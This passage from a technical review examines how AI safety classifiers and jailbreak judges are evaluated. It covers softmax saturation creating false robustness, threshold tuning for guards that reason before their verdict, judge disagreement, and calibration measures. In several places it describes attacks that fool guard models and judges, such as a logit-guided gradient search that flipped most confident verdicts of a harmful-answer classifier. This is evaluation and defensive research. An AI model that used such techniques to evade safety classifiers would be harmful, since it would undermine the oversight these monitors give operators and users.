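| DeepWordBug | 66.7% | 48.5% | 22.9% |

For three of the four attacks, the transferred examples caused more errors than the direct attack, a sign that the direct attack is failing. But the transferred examples still left robust accuracy at more than twice the corrected figure. These attacks stop as soon as they fool the classifier they target, so many of their examples lie just beyond its decision boundary and may not fool a different one.

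### What survived the correction

Raina and colleagues then tried the high training temperature of defensive distillation on its own, without a first network to provide soft labels. Training at a temperature of 200 also produced false robustness. On Rotten Tomatoes, robust accuracy under PWWS was 61.0% before correction and 31.5% after, compared with a corrected 21.4% for a training temperature of 1, so about a quarter of the apparent gain remained. Accuracy on unaltered reviews fell by one point.

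The results on the other datasets were weaker. All figures below are for PWWS after temperature correction.

| Dataset | Task | Training temperature 1 | Best result at a higher temperature |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rotten Tomatoes | Positive or negative review | 21.4% | 31.5% |
| Tweets | Which of six emotions | 11.9% | 16.3% |
| MRPC | Do two sentences mean the same? | 28.6% | 32.8% |
| QNLI | Does a sentence answer a question? | 19.8% | 22.5% |
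| CoLA | Is a sentence grammatical? | 10.2% | 12.0% |
| AGNews | Which of four news topics | 43.0% | 42.1% |

Picking the best of several temperatures makes the method look better than it is, and some other temperatures made MRPC and QNLI classifiers less robust. The gain on the tweets came with a seven-point drop in ordinary accuracy. On AGNews, every higher temperature reduced robustness when the classifier was trained on the full dataset, but when it was trained on only 10,000 articles, a temperature of 10 raised robustness from 42.1% to 50.4%. Raina and colleagues could not explain the difference.

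High temperature also improved several kinds of adversarial training on Rotten Tomatoes, except against an attack the classifier had seen in training. The exact gains are uncertain because three of the five starting figures in that comparison match those of classifiers trained without normalised gradients to two decimal places.

Their explanation is that a high training temperature pushes the logits of different classes further apart, so an attack has to change them more to flip the decision. But defensive distillation showed that larger logits alone don't make a classifier harder to fool, so the method would have to change the classifier in some other way to make it more robust. Some of the remaining gain may also be false, because Raina and colleagues used the simple correction, which fits the temperature to unaltered texts rather than to the attack.

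Later work shows why the correction matters. *Tougher Text, Smarter Models* (Wang and Lin, 2025) compared defences for text classifiers and ranked high-temperature training and its own variant of that method highest. It credits the method with countering the illusion of robustness that Raina and colleagues showed it can produce. With a training temperature of 10, DeBERTa's robust accuracy on the same collection of film reviews rose from 9.9% to 47.8% under TextFooler. Raina and colleagues, after correction, found a rise from 18.8% to 23.2% at the same temperature. The studies used different versions of DeBERTa and trained them somewhat differently, so the figures aren't directly comparable. But Wang and Lin ran the attacks with default settings and describe no temperature correction, so much of their 38-point gain may be false.

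*Exploring the Impact of Temperature Scaling in Softmax for Classification* (2025) also reports large robustness gains from training image classifiers at high temperature. The gains are against gradient attacks that push inputs away from the correct class, which is the kind of attack that saturation disrupts most.

### Has anyone tested guard models?

Neither Raina and colleagues nor Wang and Lin ran these attacks on large generative models, and none of their datasets involved safety decisions. Both papers say they left out generative models partly because encoders classify better. Wang and Lin found that Llama 3 with 8 billion parameters classified 83.8% of film reviews correctly, compared with 90.7% for DeBERTa. But they only prompted Llama to do the task, whereas developers train guard models specifically to classify, so Llama's weaker result doesn't justify leaving guard models out.

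No published study from 2025 or 2026 appears to have repeated the experiment on a generative guard model by running an attack with and without a corrected temperature and comparing the errors found. It is therefore unclear whether saturation makes these guards look more robust under attack than they are.

In the closest work, *Guarding the Meaning*, Pinneri and Louizos (2025) had a language model paraphrase chatbot answers and checked whether six guard models changed their verdicts. They grouped the original answers by the guard's safety score and reported the share in each group with at least one paraphrase that flipped the verdict. When they raised the temperature of the ShieldGemma guards, this share fell from about 50% to 3% among answers scoring between 0.25 and 0.75.

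Temperature scaling changed no verdicts, because the threshold was 0.5. It only moved answers between score groups. At a temperature of 5, which Pinneri and Louizos used for ShieldGemma, the middle group includes every answer with an original score between about 0.004 and 0.996. Many of these answers were originally far from the threshold and unlikely to flip, so they lower the group's average flip rate. Pinneri and Louizos conclude that temperature scaling can make a guard more consistent, but it can't have changed the total number of flips at this threshold.

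Their study shows that temperature can change a reported robustness figure for real guards. It doesn't test the effect that Raina and colleagues found, because the paraphrases were prepared before the guard scored them and no search used the guard's probabilities.

Overconfidence is common in safety classification. Liu and colleagues found it in WildGuard and three versions of Llama Guard, though not in Aegis-Guard or MD-Judge, and *Safety-Flag* (2026) found it in every general-purpose language model it tested as a moderator. But ordinary overconfidence may not be enough to disrupt an attack. Raina and colleagues' ordinary DeBERTa had an average confidence of 97.1% and an accuracy of only 89.0%, yet correcting its temperature barely changed its measured robustness. The attacks failed badly only on classifiers with an average confidence above 99.9%.

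## What do current evaluations of safety classifiers measure?

Most evaluations of guard models use a fixed set of texts rather than attacks guided by the guard's score. Evaluators count the guard's verdicts or measure how well its scores separate harmful texts from harmless ones. Softmax preserves the order of the scores and leaves verdicts unchanged, so saturation can distort these results only through rounding. It can distort results more when evaluators report how much a probability changed.

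| What the evaluator reports | What the number depends on | Could saturation distort it? |
|---|---|---|
| Precision, recall, F1 or false-positive rate at a fixed threshold | Decisions | Only if rounding moves a score across the threshold |
| Area under the precision-recall or ROC curve | Ranking of the texts | Only through ties |
| Recall or attack success at a fixed, low refusal rate | Ranking near the threshold | Yes, if many scores tie there |
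| Share of texts whose verdict flips under paraphrase | Decisions | Only if the evaluator groups the texts by score |
| Variance of the score under paraphrase | Size of the probability | Yes |
| Attack success rate from a judge model or keyword list | The judge's decisions | Not for fixed prompts, but yes if the attack's search followed a saturated score |

### Verdicts at a fixed threshold

Precision is the share of flagged texts that are unsafe, and recall is the share of unsafe texts that the guard flags. F1 combines them as 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall), so it is high only when both are high.

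OpenAI's *Performance and baseline evaluations of gpt-oss-safeguard-120b and gpt-oss-safeguard-20b* (2025) covers two guard models that read an operator's written policy and reason about it before giving a label. On a moderation dataset that OpenAI released in 2022, both models had an F1 of 82.9%. On ToxicChat, a set of real user queries to a chatbot, the larger model scored 79.3% and the smaller one 79.9%.

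In an internal test, OpenAI gave the guards several policies at once and counted an answer as correct only if it matched the right label for every policy. The larger guard got 46.3% right and the smaller one 43.6%. These figures look poor partly because the test is strict. A guard that was right 90% of the time on each of seven unrelated policies would get all seven right only 48% of the time.

The figures in this report are rates based on labels, not on probabilities or logits. Saturation can't have affected them, but they also don't show how close any text came to a different label.

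Chu and colleagues tested TWGuard on 665 Taiwanese prompts, 133 unsafe and 532 safe. Llama Guard 3, which they fine-tuned to make TWGuard, missed 58 of the unsafe prompts and wrongly flagged 14 of the safe ones, for an F1 of 0.676. TWGuard's F1 was 0.965. Its false-positive rate of 0.002 corresponds to one wrongly flagged prompt, so the true rate could plausibly be as high as 1%.

F1 also changes with the share of unsafe texts in the test. In the larger collection from which Chu and colleagues drew their test, 7.18% of prompts were unsafe. At that share, Llama Guard 3 with the same error rates would have an F1 of about 0.59 instead of 0.68, because a larger fraction of the prompts it flagged would be safe.

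A guard that returns only labels can still have more than one operating point. Qwen3Guard labels texts safe, controversial or unsafe, so Chu and colleagues scored it twice, once counting "controversial" as unsafe and once as safe. Counting it as unsafe improved F1 but tripled the false-positive rate.

### Rankings by the verdict token's probability

Evaluators can avoid relying on one threshold by measuring performance across all of them. The precision-recall curve plots precision against recall as the threshold changes, and the area under it (AUPRC) is close to 1 if nearly all unsafe texts score above nearly all safe ones. The ROC curve plots recall against the false-positive rate, and the area under it is the probability that a randomly chosen unsafe text scores higher than a randomly chosen safe one, with ties counting as half.

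A guard that writes "safe" or "unsafe" doesn't supply a numerical score, so evaluators derive one from the probability of the verdict token. Chu and colleagues do this with a protocol they trace to Llama Guard. The score is the token's probability if the verdict is "unsafe", or 1 minus that probability if it is "safe". They then calculate precision and recall at thresholds from 0 to 1 and compute the area under the precision-recall curve.

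Only the order of the scores matters, so replacing them with log-odds would give the same area in exact arithmetic. But rounding can create ties, and the subtraction for "safe" verdicts makes ties more likely. In 32-bit precision, p(safe) rounds to 1 once the log-odds of "unsafe" fall below about −17, so every text below that point gets a score of 0. Storing p(unsafe) directly could keep the scores of such texts distinct down to log-odds of about −103.

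Tied scores can make a guard look better. Suppose rounding turned every Llama Guard 3 score in this test into 0 or 1, leaving only the verdicts. The precision-recall curve would then have one point between its two ends, at a recall of 0.564 and a precision of 0.843. Chu and colleagues compute the area under the curve by joining neighbouring points with straight lines, which would give about 0.75, compared with the 0.654 they report for the real scores. Discarding everything but the verdicts would raise the area because a long straight line overstates the precision available between two distant points. Summing steps instead would give about 0.56.

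For TWGuard, the same calculation gives 0.97 with or without the rounding. When a guard makes few mistakes, it is hard to tell from its AUPRC whether its scores contain useful detail or are nearly all 0 or 1.

Lek, Mălan and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Reconstructed*, describe a guard that doesn't start from a verdict token. Their LLaDA-Guard hides parts of the text and estimates how well it can fill them in, first on the assumption that the text is unsafe and then on the assumption that it is safe. The score is the difference between the two log-likelihoods:

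s = log p(text | unsafe) − log p(text | safe)

If safe and unsafe texts are equally common, s is the log-odds of "unsafe", and the sigmoid turns it into a probability. Lek and colleagues compared the guard with others mainly by F1 and AUPRC on seven benchmarks. The guard had the best average F1 and nearly the best average AUPRC. Both measures would be the same on the log-odds scale and the probability scale.

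The scale matters more in another test by Lek and colleagues. They revealed prompts to several guards a little at a time and plotted the probability of "unsafe". They expected the probability to rise gradually as evidence accumulated, but the verdict-token guards jumped to very high confidence when a suspicious phrase appeared. The researchers interpret this as a sign that the guards rely on shortcuts.

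A sudden jump in probability can also come from a steady change in log-odds, as with the toy guard whose log-odds were 20 − 4d. The stronger evidence for shortcuts is that moving the suspicious phrase elsewhere in the prompt could reverse a guard's decision. A plot of log-odds would show how much of each jump came from the phrase itself.

### Attack success at a fixed refusal rate

Operators of large chatbots can tolerate very few false alarms, so they may care little about a classifier's performance at an ordinary threshold. They can instead choose the threshold that gives an acceptable refusal rate on harmless traffic, then measure how many harmful texts still get through.

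In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) tested the classifiers that Anthropic uses to stop its Claude models from helping with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. They set each classifier's threshold so that it refused 0.1% of the conversations in WildChat, a public collection of real chats. They ran it on about 7,000 exchanges in which human testers had tried to obtain harmful information. Their best linear probe, a simple classifier that reads the chatbot's internal activity, had an attack success rate of about 1.4%.

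This measure depends only on how conversations rank near a threshold at the high end of the scale. If more than 0.1% of harmless conversations had probabilities that rounded to exactly 1, no threshold on the rounded probability could produce a refusal rate of 0.1%, because the operator would have to refuse all the tied conversations or none. A threshold on the logits would avoid this problem.

Cunningham and colleagues do use logits inside the system. The deployed version runs the probe on all traffic and sends suspicious exchanges to a second classifier. It then combines the two logits, with weights of 0.55 for the probe and 0.45 for the second classifier. If the probe's log-odds are 10 and the second classifier's are −4, the combined log-odds are 3.7, or a probability of 0.98. If the probe's log-odds were 20, the combined log-odds would be 9.2. Averaging the probabilities with the same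 weights would give 0.56 in both cases, because the probe's probability is already almost 1 at log-odds of 10.

The published results include rates but no logits. In a trial on real traffic in December 2025, the system flagged 0.05% of queries. Cunningham and colleagues compare this with the 0.38% in *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025). That figure was the increase in refusals on 5,000 sampled Claude.ai conversations, or about 19 conversations. In their own table, the previous generation's refusal rate is 0.073%, which is much closer to 0.05%. Two intermediate designs had lower rates than the final system, at 0.038% and 0.036%.

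They also report that human testers found one serious vulnerability in about 198,000 attempts against the final system and 13 in 695,000 against the previous generation. The rate fell from 0.019 to 0.005 per thousand attempts, but the counts are small. If the two systems were equally vulnerable, a result at least this favourable to the new one would occur by chance about 15% of the time. Saturation probably doesn't explain the low count, because human testers don't follow the gradient of a probability.

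### Figures for deployed products

Developers' product announcements contain less detail, and the numbers in them also describe decisions. When Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, it said the model's safeguards triggered in less than 5% of sessions on average. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) reports that an update reduced biology-related "fallbacks", in which a less capable model takes over, by about 85%. Either a better classifier or a higher threshold could cause such a drop, and the figure doesn't measure how many harmful requests get through.

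Anthropic's system card for Claude Fable 5.1 describes its cybersecurity classifiers as having a "wider safety margin", meaning that they block some harmless requests as a precaution. The term does not refer to a difference between logits.

The underlying scores are harder to interpret when a safety system has several stages. According to OpenAI, small, fast classifiers with high recall first pick out text on sensitive subjects such as biology, and a larger reasoning model then reviews it. A first-stage classifier may correctly score a harmless biology question close to 1, because it only detects the subject. An auditor who recorded the logits of such a system would need to know which stage produced them.

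OpenAI's report on its guard models also uses "saturate" in a different sense, to mean that recent models score so close to the maximum on its standard test for disallowed content that the test no longer separates them. For instructions on violent wrongdoing, all four models in the report scored 1.000. On a harder set based on real conversations, their scores ranged from 0.657 to 0.817. A harder test solves this problem, but softmax saturation can occur on any test.

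### Paraphrase tests

A paraphrase test measures whether a guard gives the same judgement when the wording changes but the meaning doesn't. In an example of failure from Pinneri and Louizos, a guard gave "I am sorry, I cannot answer that" a safety score of 0.98 but "I cannot engage in unsafe conversations" only 0.41, so it labelled the second refusal unsafe.

Among answers that the guards had confidently labelled safe, at least one paraphrase flipped the verdict in 0.06% to 0.80% of cases, depending on the guard. Among answers confidently labelled unsafe, the range was 36% to 75%. Some guards had probably labelled very few answers confidently unsafe, since several of these rates are round figures such as 50%, 60% and 75%.

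The scale of a classifier's scores doesn't affect whether its verdict flips, but it does affect how examples are grouped by confidence, as Pinneri and Louizos's temperature experiment showed.

They also measured the spread of the scores across paraphrases, which saturation directly affects. The drop from 0.98 to 0.41 is a change of about 4.3 in log-odds. If a different guard started at 0.9999 and its log-odds fell by the same amount, its score would be 0.993, a drop of 0.007 instead of 0.57. A guard can therefore appear more consistent simply because it is more confident.

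The training method that Pinneri and Louizos propose uses both log-odds and probabilities. It converts the scores of a set of paraphrases to log-odds, checks whether a few outliers skew them, and chooses a common target accordingly. It then penalises the distance between each paraphrase's probability and the target probability. This penalty is small when the scores are all near 0 or all near 1, even if their log-odds differ widely. Training with this method cut the variability across paraphrases by about 58%. An evaluator would also need to measure the spread in log-odds to tell how much of this reduction came from steadier judgements and how much from more extreme probabilities.

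### Judges of attack success

Attack success rates have a different weak point, the judge that decides which answers are harmful. Most researchers leave this to software.

The crudest judges look for phrases typical of refusals. *Systematic Evaluation of Adversarial Jailbreaking Attacks and Defenses* (Niloy and Rahaman, 2026) used a judge that counted an answer as a successful attack unless it contained a refusal phrase from a fixed list or was shorter than 50 characters. This judge gave an attack success rate of 40.8% on 250 answers from Llama-3.1-8B, while a language model that judged the content of the same answers gave 18.4%.

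Much of the gap came from punctuation. The list contained only straight apostrophes, so the judge missed refusals in which the chatbot wrote "can't" with a curly one. These refusals made up 49 of the 102 supposed successes, and removing them lowers the rate to 21.2%. Niloy and Rahaman haven't yet checked the second judge against human labels, so 18.4% may also be wrong.

More elaborate judges disagree just as much. *How Reliable Is Your Jailbreak Judge?* (Gao, 2026) compared four of them with the majority verdict of three people on 596 chatbot answers. One was the HarmBench classifier, a model trained to recognise harmful answers, and the others were general-purpose chat models given short instructions. The last column, calculated from Gao's figures, shows the attack success rate that each judge would have reported.

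| Judge | Precision | Recall | Answers labelled harmful |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human majority | – | – | 45% |
| HarmBench classifier | 0.835 | 0.974 | 53% |
| Phi-3.5-mini | 0.810 | 0.648 | 36% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.940 | 0.174 | 8% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 0.889 | 0.059 | 3% |

So the same answers could support either the claim that attacks nearly always fail or the claim that they succeed more than half the time. Gao didn't tune the instructions for the chat models, and better wording might have improved their recall.

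Gao suggests correcting the HarmBench classifier's results by multiplying the reported attack success rate by its precision. On this dataset, that gives 44%, close to the human figure. But precision depends on how common harmful answers are, so the correction doesn't carry over to other datasets. If v is the true rate, r the judge's recall and f the share of harmless answers it wrongly flags, then:

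reported rate = f + (r − f) × v

For this classifier, f is about 0.16. If only 5% of answers were actually harmful, it would flag 20%, and multiplying by 0.835 would only lower that to 17%. Solving the formula for v gives the correct 5%, as long as r and f are the same on the new data.

*MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (Maple, Yucel and colleagues, 2026) tested eight chatbots on 264 harmful requests, first in plain form and then rewritten using known attack methods. The share of unsafe answers rose from 11.08% to 18.65%. An automated evaluator made up of several language models judged each answer safe or unsafe, without giving a confidence score. Maple and colleagues compared its verdicts with human labels and found that it had passed 16.4% of unsafe answers and flagged 37.9% of safe ones.

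These error rates can't hold for the benchmark. By the formula, an evaluator that flags 37.9% of safe answers would produce a rate of at least 37.9% even if every answer were safe, yet the reported rates were far lower. The evaluator must have flagged a smaller share of safe answers on the benchmark than among the 859 answers with human labels. Those 859 answers all came from attacks and may have included fewer plain refusals than the benchmark.

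The true gap is therefore uncertain. If r and f were the same with and without attacks, the reported gap would equal the true gap multiplied by r − f, so the evaluator's errors would make it too small. If the evaluator raised more false alarms on the odd-looking answers that attacks produce, the reported gap could be too large. Maple and colleagues warn against treating the rates as precise. They argue that the evaluator is stable enough to rank chatbots, though they acknowledge that its errors may differ between chatbots.

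A judge can also be more reliable for one chatbot than another. *MultiBreak* (2026), a benchmark of attacks spread over several turns of conversation, compared Llama Guard's verdicts with human ones. They agreed on 92.6% of answers from Llama 3.1-8B but only 77.2% of those from DeepSeek-7B. For DeepSeek-7B, Cohen's kappa, which is 0 when agreement is no better than chance and 1 when it is perfect, was only 0.145. This implies that chance alone would have produced about 73% agreement.

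Gao also attacked the judges, in one of the few studies to run a gradient search against a safety classifier built on a large language model. The search lowered the difference between the logits for "Yes" and "No", so softmax couldn't flatten its loss. It reversed 21 of 30 verdicts in which the HarmBench classifier had confidently and correctly called an answer harmful. A simpler search guided by the classifier's probability reversed 1 of 15. The comparison doesn't show that using logits caused the higher success rate, because the simpler search also used no gradient and could only choose from a fixed list of changes.

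For the nine verdicts that survived the gradient search, Gao reports final probabilities between 0.93 and 1.0. A probability of 0.93 corresponds to log-odds of 2.6, which is fairly close to a flip. A probability shown as 1.0 could mean log-odds of 6 or 60, so a reader can't tell whether a longer search would have had a good chance of success.

### How large are the other errors?

*LLM-Safety Evaluations Lack Robustness* (Beyer, Xhonneux et al., 2025) argues that several sources of error, including small datasets, make many comparisons between attacks and defences unreliable. Researchers commonly test 100 to 500 harmful prompts. If 75 of 150 attacks succeed, the 95% confidence interval for the true success rate runs from 41.7% to 58.3%.

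Details of the set-up can similarly affect an attack's measured success rate. Beyer and colleagues ran one attack on one chatbot with several reasonable choices of conversation format, numerical precision and rules about which tokens the attack could use. Success rates ranged from 71% to 85%. The rate was 47% without a system message (the standing instructions that come before a conversation). In another experiment, mishandling a single invisible space token lowered the success rate by 28%.

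Two widely used judges also scored more than five million answers. Their attack success rates differed by up to 25% for individual attacks and up to 24% for individual chatbots. Judge errors accumulate when an attack can be repeated many times and needs only one success. If a judge wrongly flags 1% of harmless answers and its errors are independent, an attack that never works has a 63% chance of being credited with a success within 100 attempts.

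The table compares these errors with the effect that Raina and colleagues found for saturation in DeBERTa, which isn't a guard model.

| Source of error | Size of the effect, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| Choice among Gao's four judges | Up to 50 |
| Choice between the two judges in Beyer and colleagues' study | Up to 25 |
| Niloy and Rahaman's keyword list instead of a content judge | 22 |
| Conversation format, precision and token rules | 14 |
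| Sampling error with 150 prompts | 8 in either direction |
| Saturation, ordinary DeBERTa | About 0 |
| Saturation, DeBERTa made extremely overconfident | 39 |

These figures show only roughly how large each effect is, because they come from different tasks and some rows give the worst case a study found. Saturation can matter as much as a bad judge, but so far only in extremely confident classifiers and under attacks guided by the classifier's score. Judge error affects nearly every published attack success rate.

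The errors also need different remedies. More prompts reduce sampling error, but they don't correct a biased judge or help a search that has stalled on a saturated score. A biased judge can make the classifier look more or less robust than it is, while a stalled search can only miss the classifier's errors and make it look more robust. The two errors can cancel out if, for example, the search finds half the successful attacks it should and the judge counts twice as many successes as the search found. The reported rate is then correct by accident, and fixing only the judge will make it less accurate.

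## How saturated are safety classifiers' scores, and what does that cost?

In Raina and colleagues' experiments, attacks failed badly only on text classifiers with an average confidence above 99.9%. Some safety classifiers are that confident, especially those that write out their reasoning before giving a verdict. The best-documented drawback is that when nearly every score is 0 or 1, an operator may find no threshold that keeps false alarms rare and still catches most harmful texts.

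### Guards that reason before the verdict

*When Are Reasoning-Based Guardrails Not Efficient?* (Na, 2026) compares two guards for chatbots that handle both images and text. One has 3 billion parameters and writes out its reasoning before its verdict. The other, Na's own ResponseGuard, has 2 billion and outputs a score without writing anything. They judged chatbot answers about equally well, with F1 scores of 76.6% and 77.3%. But 99.8% of the reasoning guard's scores were at 0 or 1, and it kept only about a tenth of its recall when Na limited false alarms to 1% of harmless texts.

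ResponseGuard's design prevents such extreme scores. It compares its internal representation of a text with a few learned reference points for safe and harmful content. The similarity measure has a fixed range, which keeps the log-odds between −10 and 10 and the probabilities between 0.00005 and 0.99995. But Na doesn't report ResponseGuard's recall at the 1% limit, and the two guards have different base models and training objectives, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of reasoning.

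Chegini, Kazemi and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning's Razor*, come closer to isolating it. They fine-tuned a Llama model with 8 billion parameters to label texts as safe or unsafe, then scored it with and without written reasoning, calculating both scores from the logits of the two verdict tokens. Reasoning improved overall accuracy. At a threshold of 0.5, the model with reasoning caught 76.9% of unsafe texts on average across nine test sets, but it wrongly flagged 15.3% of safe ones. When they raised the threshold until at most 1% of safe texts were flagged, the model caught 13.8% of unsafe texts with reasoning and 40.0% without it.

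To see where the confidence came from, they cut the reasoning off after each token and read the verdict probabilities at that point. In one example, a Llama model without safety training gave a harmless text a 9% probability of being unsafe at the start and 99% by the end, a rise from −2.3 to 4.6 in log-odds. The average across false alarms also rose steadily as the reasoning went on.

Chegini and colleagues call these scores polarised because most are below 0.1 or above 0.9. But 0.9 corresponds to log-odds of only 2.2. Guards with typical log-odds of 3 and 30 would both look polarised by this standard, though rounding would be a problem only for the second.

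### Why tied scores leave no threshold to tune

Suppose a guard scores 900 of 1,000 harmful texts and 100 of 1,000 harmless ones at 1, and all the rest at 0. Any threshold above 0 and up to 1 gives a recall of 90% and a false-positive rate of 10%. A threshold above 1 blocks nothing. An operator who can accept false alarms on only 1% of harmless texts has no useful threshold.

The operator could block a random tenth of the flagged texts, which would lower the false-positive rate to 1% and the recall to 9%, a tenth of its original value. Na reports the same fraction but doesn't explain how the calculation handled ties.

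Whether log-odds would help depends on what caused the ties. If rounding caused them, the log-odds still contain the order that the probabilities lost. If the model assigns the same confidence to its correct verdicts and its errors, log-odds would break the ties, but the resulting order would be no better than random.

Neither study tested which explanation is right, and one of Chegini and colleagues' results fits either. On one set of chatbot answers, the model with reasoning caught 97.4% of the harmful answers while wrongly flagging 17.9% of the harmless ones. At a false-positive rate of 5%, it caught only 2.6%. Blocking a random subset of the flagged answers would have caught about 27% at the same false-positive rate. Either many answers tied for the highest score, so no threshold could separate them, or some harmless answers scored among the highest.

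Ties can also arise without softmax. *ConformalGuard* (Bista, Jadhav and colleagues, 2026) asked two older chatbots, Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-4o, for the probability that an email was phishing. Both tended to give round numbers, so Claude Sonnet 4's answers took only 11 distinct values and GPT-4o's only 10. The paper compared the chatbots with a fine-tuned BERT classifier at a target false-positive rate of 1%.

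They set thresholds in two ways. The usual method picks the threshold that meets the target on a validation set. The stricter method, conformal calibration, flags an email only if at most 19 of 2,000 known legitimate emails score at least as high.

| Classifier | Distinct scores | Threshold | Recall | False-positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 1,176 | Usual | 99.6% | 0.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 11 | Usual | 93.8% | 4.0% |
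| Claude Sonnet 4 | 11 | Strict | 87.5% | 0.8% |
| GPT-4o | 10 | Usual | 88.7% | 1.5% |
| GPT-4o | 10 | Strict | 56.4% | 0.1% |
| GPT-4o, average of three runs | 105 | Strict | 73.2% | 0.5% |

Temperature scaling didn't change the results for either chatbot. It replaces the 11 values with 11 others in the same order, and the threshold still falls between the same two. Converting the scores to log-odds wouldn't help either, because every email with a score of 0.9 would get the same log-odds, 2.2.

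Averaging three runs with random sampling gave GPT-4o finer scores and better recall. But a single run with random sampling produced 33 distinct scores and a recall of only 28.5%, about half the recall of the version with 10 distinct scores. Finer scores help only if the extra detail reflects real differences between the emails.

Guards that don't write out their reasoning seem to leave more room for tuning the threshold. *SEA-SafeguardBench* (2025), a safety benchmark for Southeast Asian languages and cultures, tested three models at different thresholds. For the fine-tuned guards ShieldGemma 9B and Llama Guard 3 8B, F1 peaked at a threshold of about 0.1 and fell as the threshold rose. For Gemma-3 27B, a general-purpose model not fine-tuned as a guard, F1 barely changed. But thresholds from 0.1 to 0.9 cover only log-odds from −2.2 to 2.2, so such a model might still have a useful threshold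 outside this range.

### Would more precise scores help?

Liu and Zhao (2026), in *Memory Is a Derivation*, examined an extreme case of saturation in language models used as verifiers, not safety classifiers. The verifier checks whether a note that an AI agent wants to save follows from its earlier conversations. It answers yes or no, and the software reads the probabilities of the 100 most likely next tokens. If the losing answer isn't among them, its exact probability is unknown, and the software can only place it at the floor, the lowest of those 100 probabilities.

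For the verifier built on Gemma-4-31B, between 84% and 99% of scores were at this floor. Liu and Zhao recovered the exact probabilities for 120 of Gemma's judgements and 33 from a Qwen model. The losing answer typically had a probability of about 10⁻¹⁰, which implies log-odds of about 23 if the winning answer had nearly all the remaining probability. Using the exact values changed none of Gemma's 120 decisions and one of Qwen's 33. That decision was nearly tied, with log-odds of 0.031, which is less than the 0.2 to 0.5 by which Qwen's log-odds typically differed between two identical runs.

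Liu and Zhao conclude that the all-or-nothing scores came from the model, not from their measurement method. This is good evidence that missing precision rarely changes a verdict when the verdict is the more probable answer. It doesn't show whether exact scores would rank the notes better, which matters more to an operator who needs a strict threshold. Liu and Zhao judged Gemma's scores unsuitable for a tuned threshold and used its default verdicts.

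The stricter the false-positive limit, the fewer harmless texts need to tie at the top of the scale to cause trouble. With a limit of 0.005%, more than one in 20,000 would be enough.

Huang, Pruthi and Dhingra (2026), in *SnapJudge*, worked at that limit. They trained detectors to sort passages from scientific papers into human-written, AI-generated and AI-polished text, and set the threshold on this score:

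s = log(exp(z₁) + exp(z₂)) − z₀

Here z₀ is the logit for human-written text, and z₁ and z₂ are those for the other two classes. The score is the log-odds that the passage is not purely human-written. They say they chose logits because probabilities with limited precision can no longer be told apart so far into the tail.

At this setting, the detectors flagged none of the human-written test passages and caught 77% to 84% of the AI-generated ones. The zero is weak evidence, because a detector with a true false-positive rate of 0.005% would flag only about one passage on average in a test this size. Huang and colleagues don't report what a threshold on probabilities would have achieved. Their earlier two-class detectors did use probabilities, and the image-based version caught more than 67% of AI-generated proofs and 80% of AI-generated prose at a stricter limit of 0.001%. Logits are the safer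 choice at such low rates, but the results don't show that probabilities would have failed.

### Expected calibration error

The usual measure of how far confidence is from accuracy is the expected calibration error (ECE). A tester sorts the predictions into bins by confidence, finds the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each bin, and averages the gaps, giving larger bins more weight:

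ECE = Σ (n_b / N) × |acc(b) − conf(b)|

Here n_b is the number of predictions in bin b, N is the total, and acc(b) and conf(b) are the bin's accuracy and average confidence. Suppose 80 of 100 predictions have an average confidence of 0.98 and an accuracy of 0.90, and the other 20 have an average confidence of 0.70 and an accuracy of 0.65. The ECE is 0.8 × 0.08 + 0.2 × 0.05, or 7.4%.

Temperature scaling reduced ResponseGuard's expected calibration error (ECE) from 4.3% to 1.5%. Among the nine guards that Liu and colleagues tested, the lowest average ECE was 14.4% for prompts (WildGuard) and 11.4% for chatbot answers (MD-Judge).

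ECE is a poor test for saturation. Raising a guard's confidence from 99% to 99.9999% changes its ECE by at most one percentage point. ECE also doesn't distinguish overconfidence from underconfidence. Liu and colleagues report that WildGuard had an F1 of 92.8% but an ECE of 34.9% on a set of adversarial prompts. With that F1, WildGuard can have misclassified at most 13.4% of the prompts, and overconfidence can't contribute more to the ECE than the error rate. If both figures are right, WildGuard must have been underconfident on many of these prompts.

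Lek and colleagues compared 13 guards on two further measures. The Brier score is the average squared difference between the probability of "unsafe" and the true label, counted as 1 or 0. The log loss is the average of −log p, where p is the probability given to the correct label, so a wrong verdict with log-odds of 20 adds about 20 to the sum before averaging. The table shows five of the guards and includes the area under the precision-recall curve (AUPRC), which measures ranking. Lower is better for every measure except AUPRC.

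| Guard | AUPRC | ECE | Brier score | Log loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaDA-Guard 8B | 92.7% | 8.8% | 0.085 | 0.33 |
| Llama Guard 3 8B | 87.3% | 9.5% | 0.098 | 0.47 |
| WildGuard 7B | 92.7% | 10.9% | 0.104 | 0.48 |
| Llama Guard 4 12B | 84.1% | 12.7% | 0.127 | 1.69 |
| Qwen3Guard 8B | 94.1% | 13.8% | 0.113 | 0.48 |

Qwen3Guard has the best ranking and the worst ECE of the five. Calibration also depends heavily on the test data. Llama Guard 3's ECE was 2.5% on one set of chatbot answers and 26.6% on another.

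Llama Guard 4 shows signs of saturation. If every score were exactly 0 or 1, the ECE and the Brier score would both equal the error rate, and this guard's ECE and Brier score are almost equal. Its log loss is about three and a half times that of Qwen3Guard or WildGuard. If Llama Guard 4 was wrong on about 12.7% of the texts and these errors produced nearly all the loss, its wrong verdicts had average log-odds of about 13. That is well above the point where bfloat16 rounds a probability to 1, but below the point where 32-bit numbers do. The estimate is rough because software often caps the loss when a probability rounds to 0.

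Lek and colleagues also measured how often each guard was wrong with a confidence above 90%. LLaDA-Guard did well on both this measure and ECE, while Qwen3Guard made substantially more of these confident errors. Such errors need not involve saturation, since 90% confidence corresponds to log-odds of only 2.2. It is also unclear whether LLaDA-Guard's unusual scoring method explains its better calibration, because when Lek and colleagues had the same model give a direct verdict instead, they compared its F1 and AUPRC but not its calibration.

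### When the underlying model changes

A classifier can be confidently wrong without being saturated. In *I Can't Believe It's Not Robust*, Sahoo, Jain and colleagues (2026) trained a simple toxicity classifier on embeddings, the lists of numbers a language model uses to represent texts. They then altered the embeddings to simulate an update to the language model, without changing the classifier.

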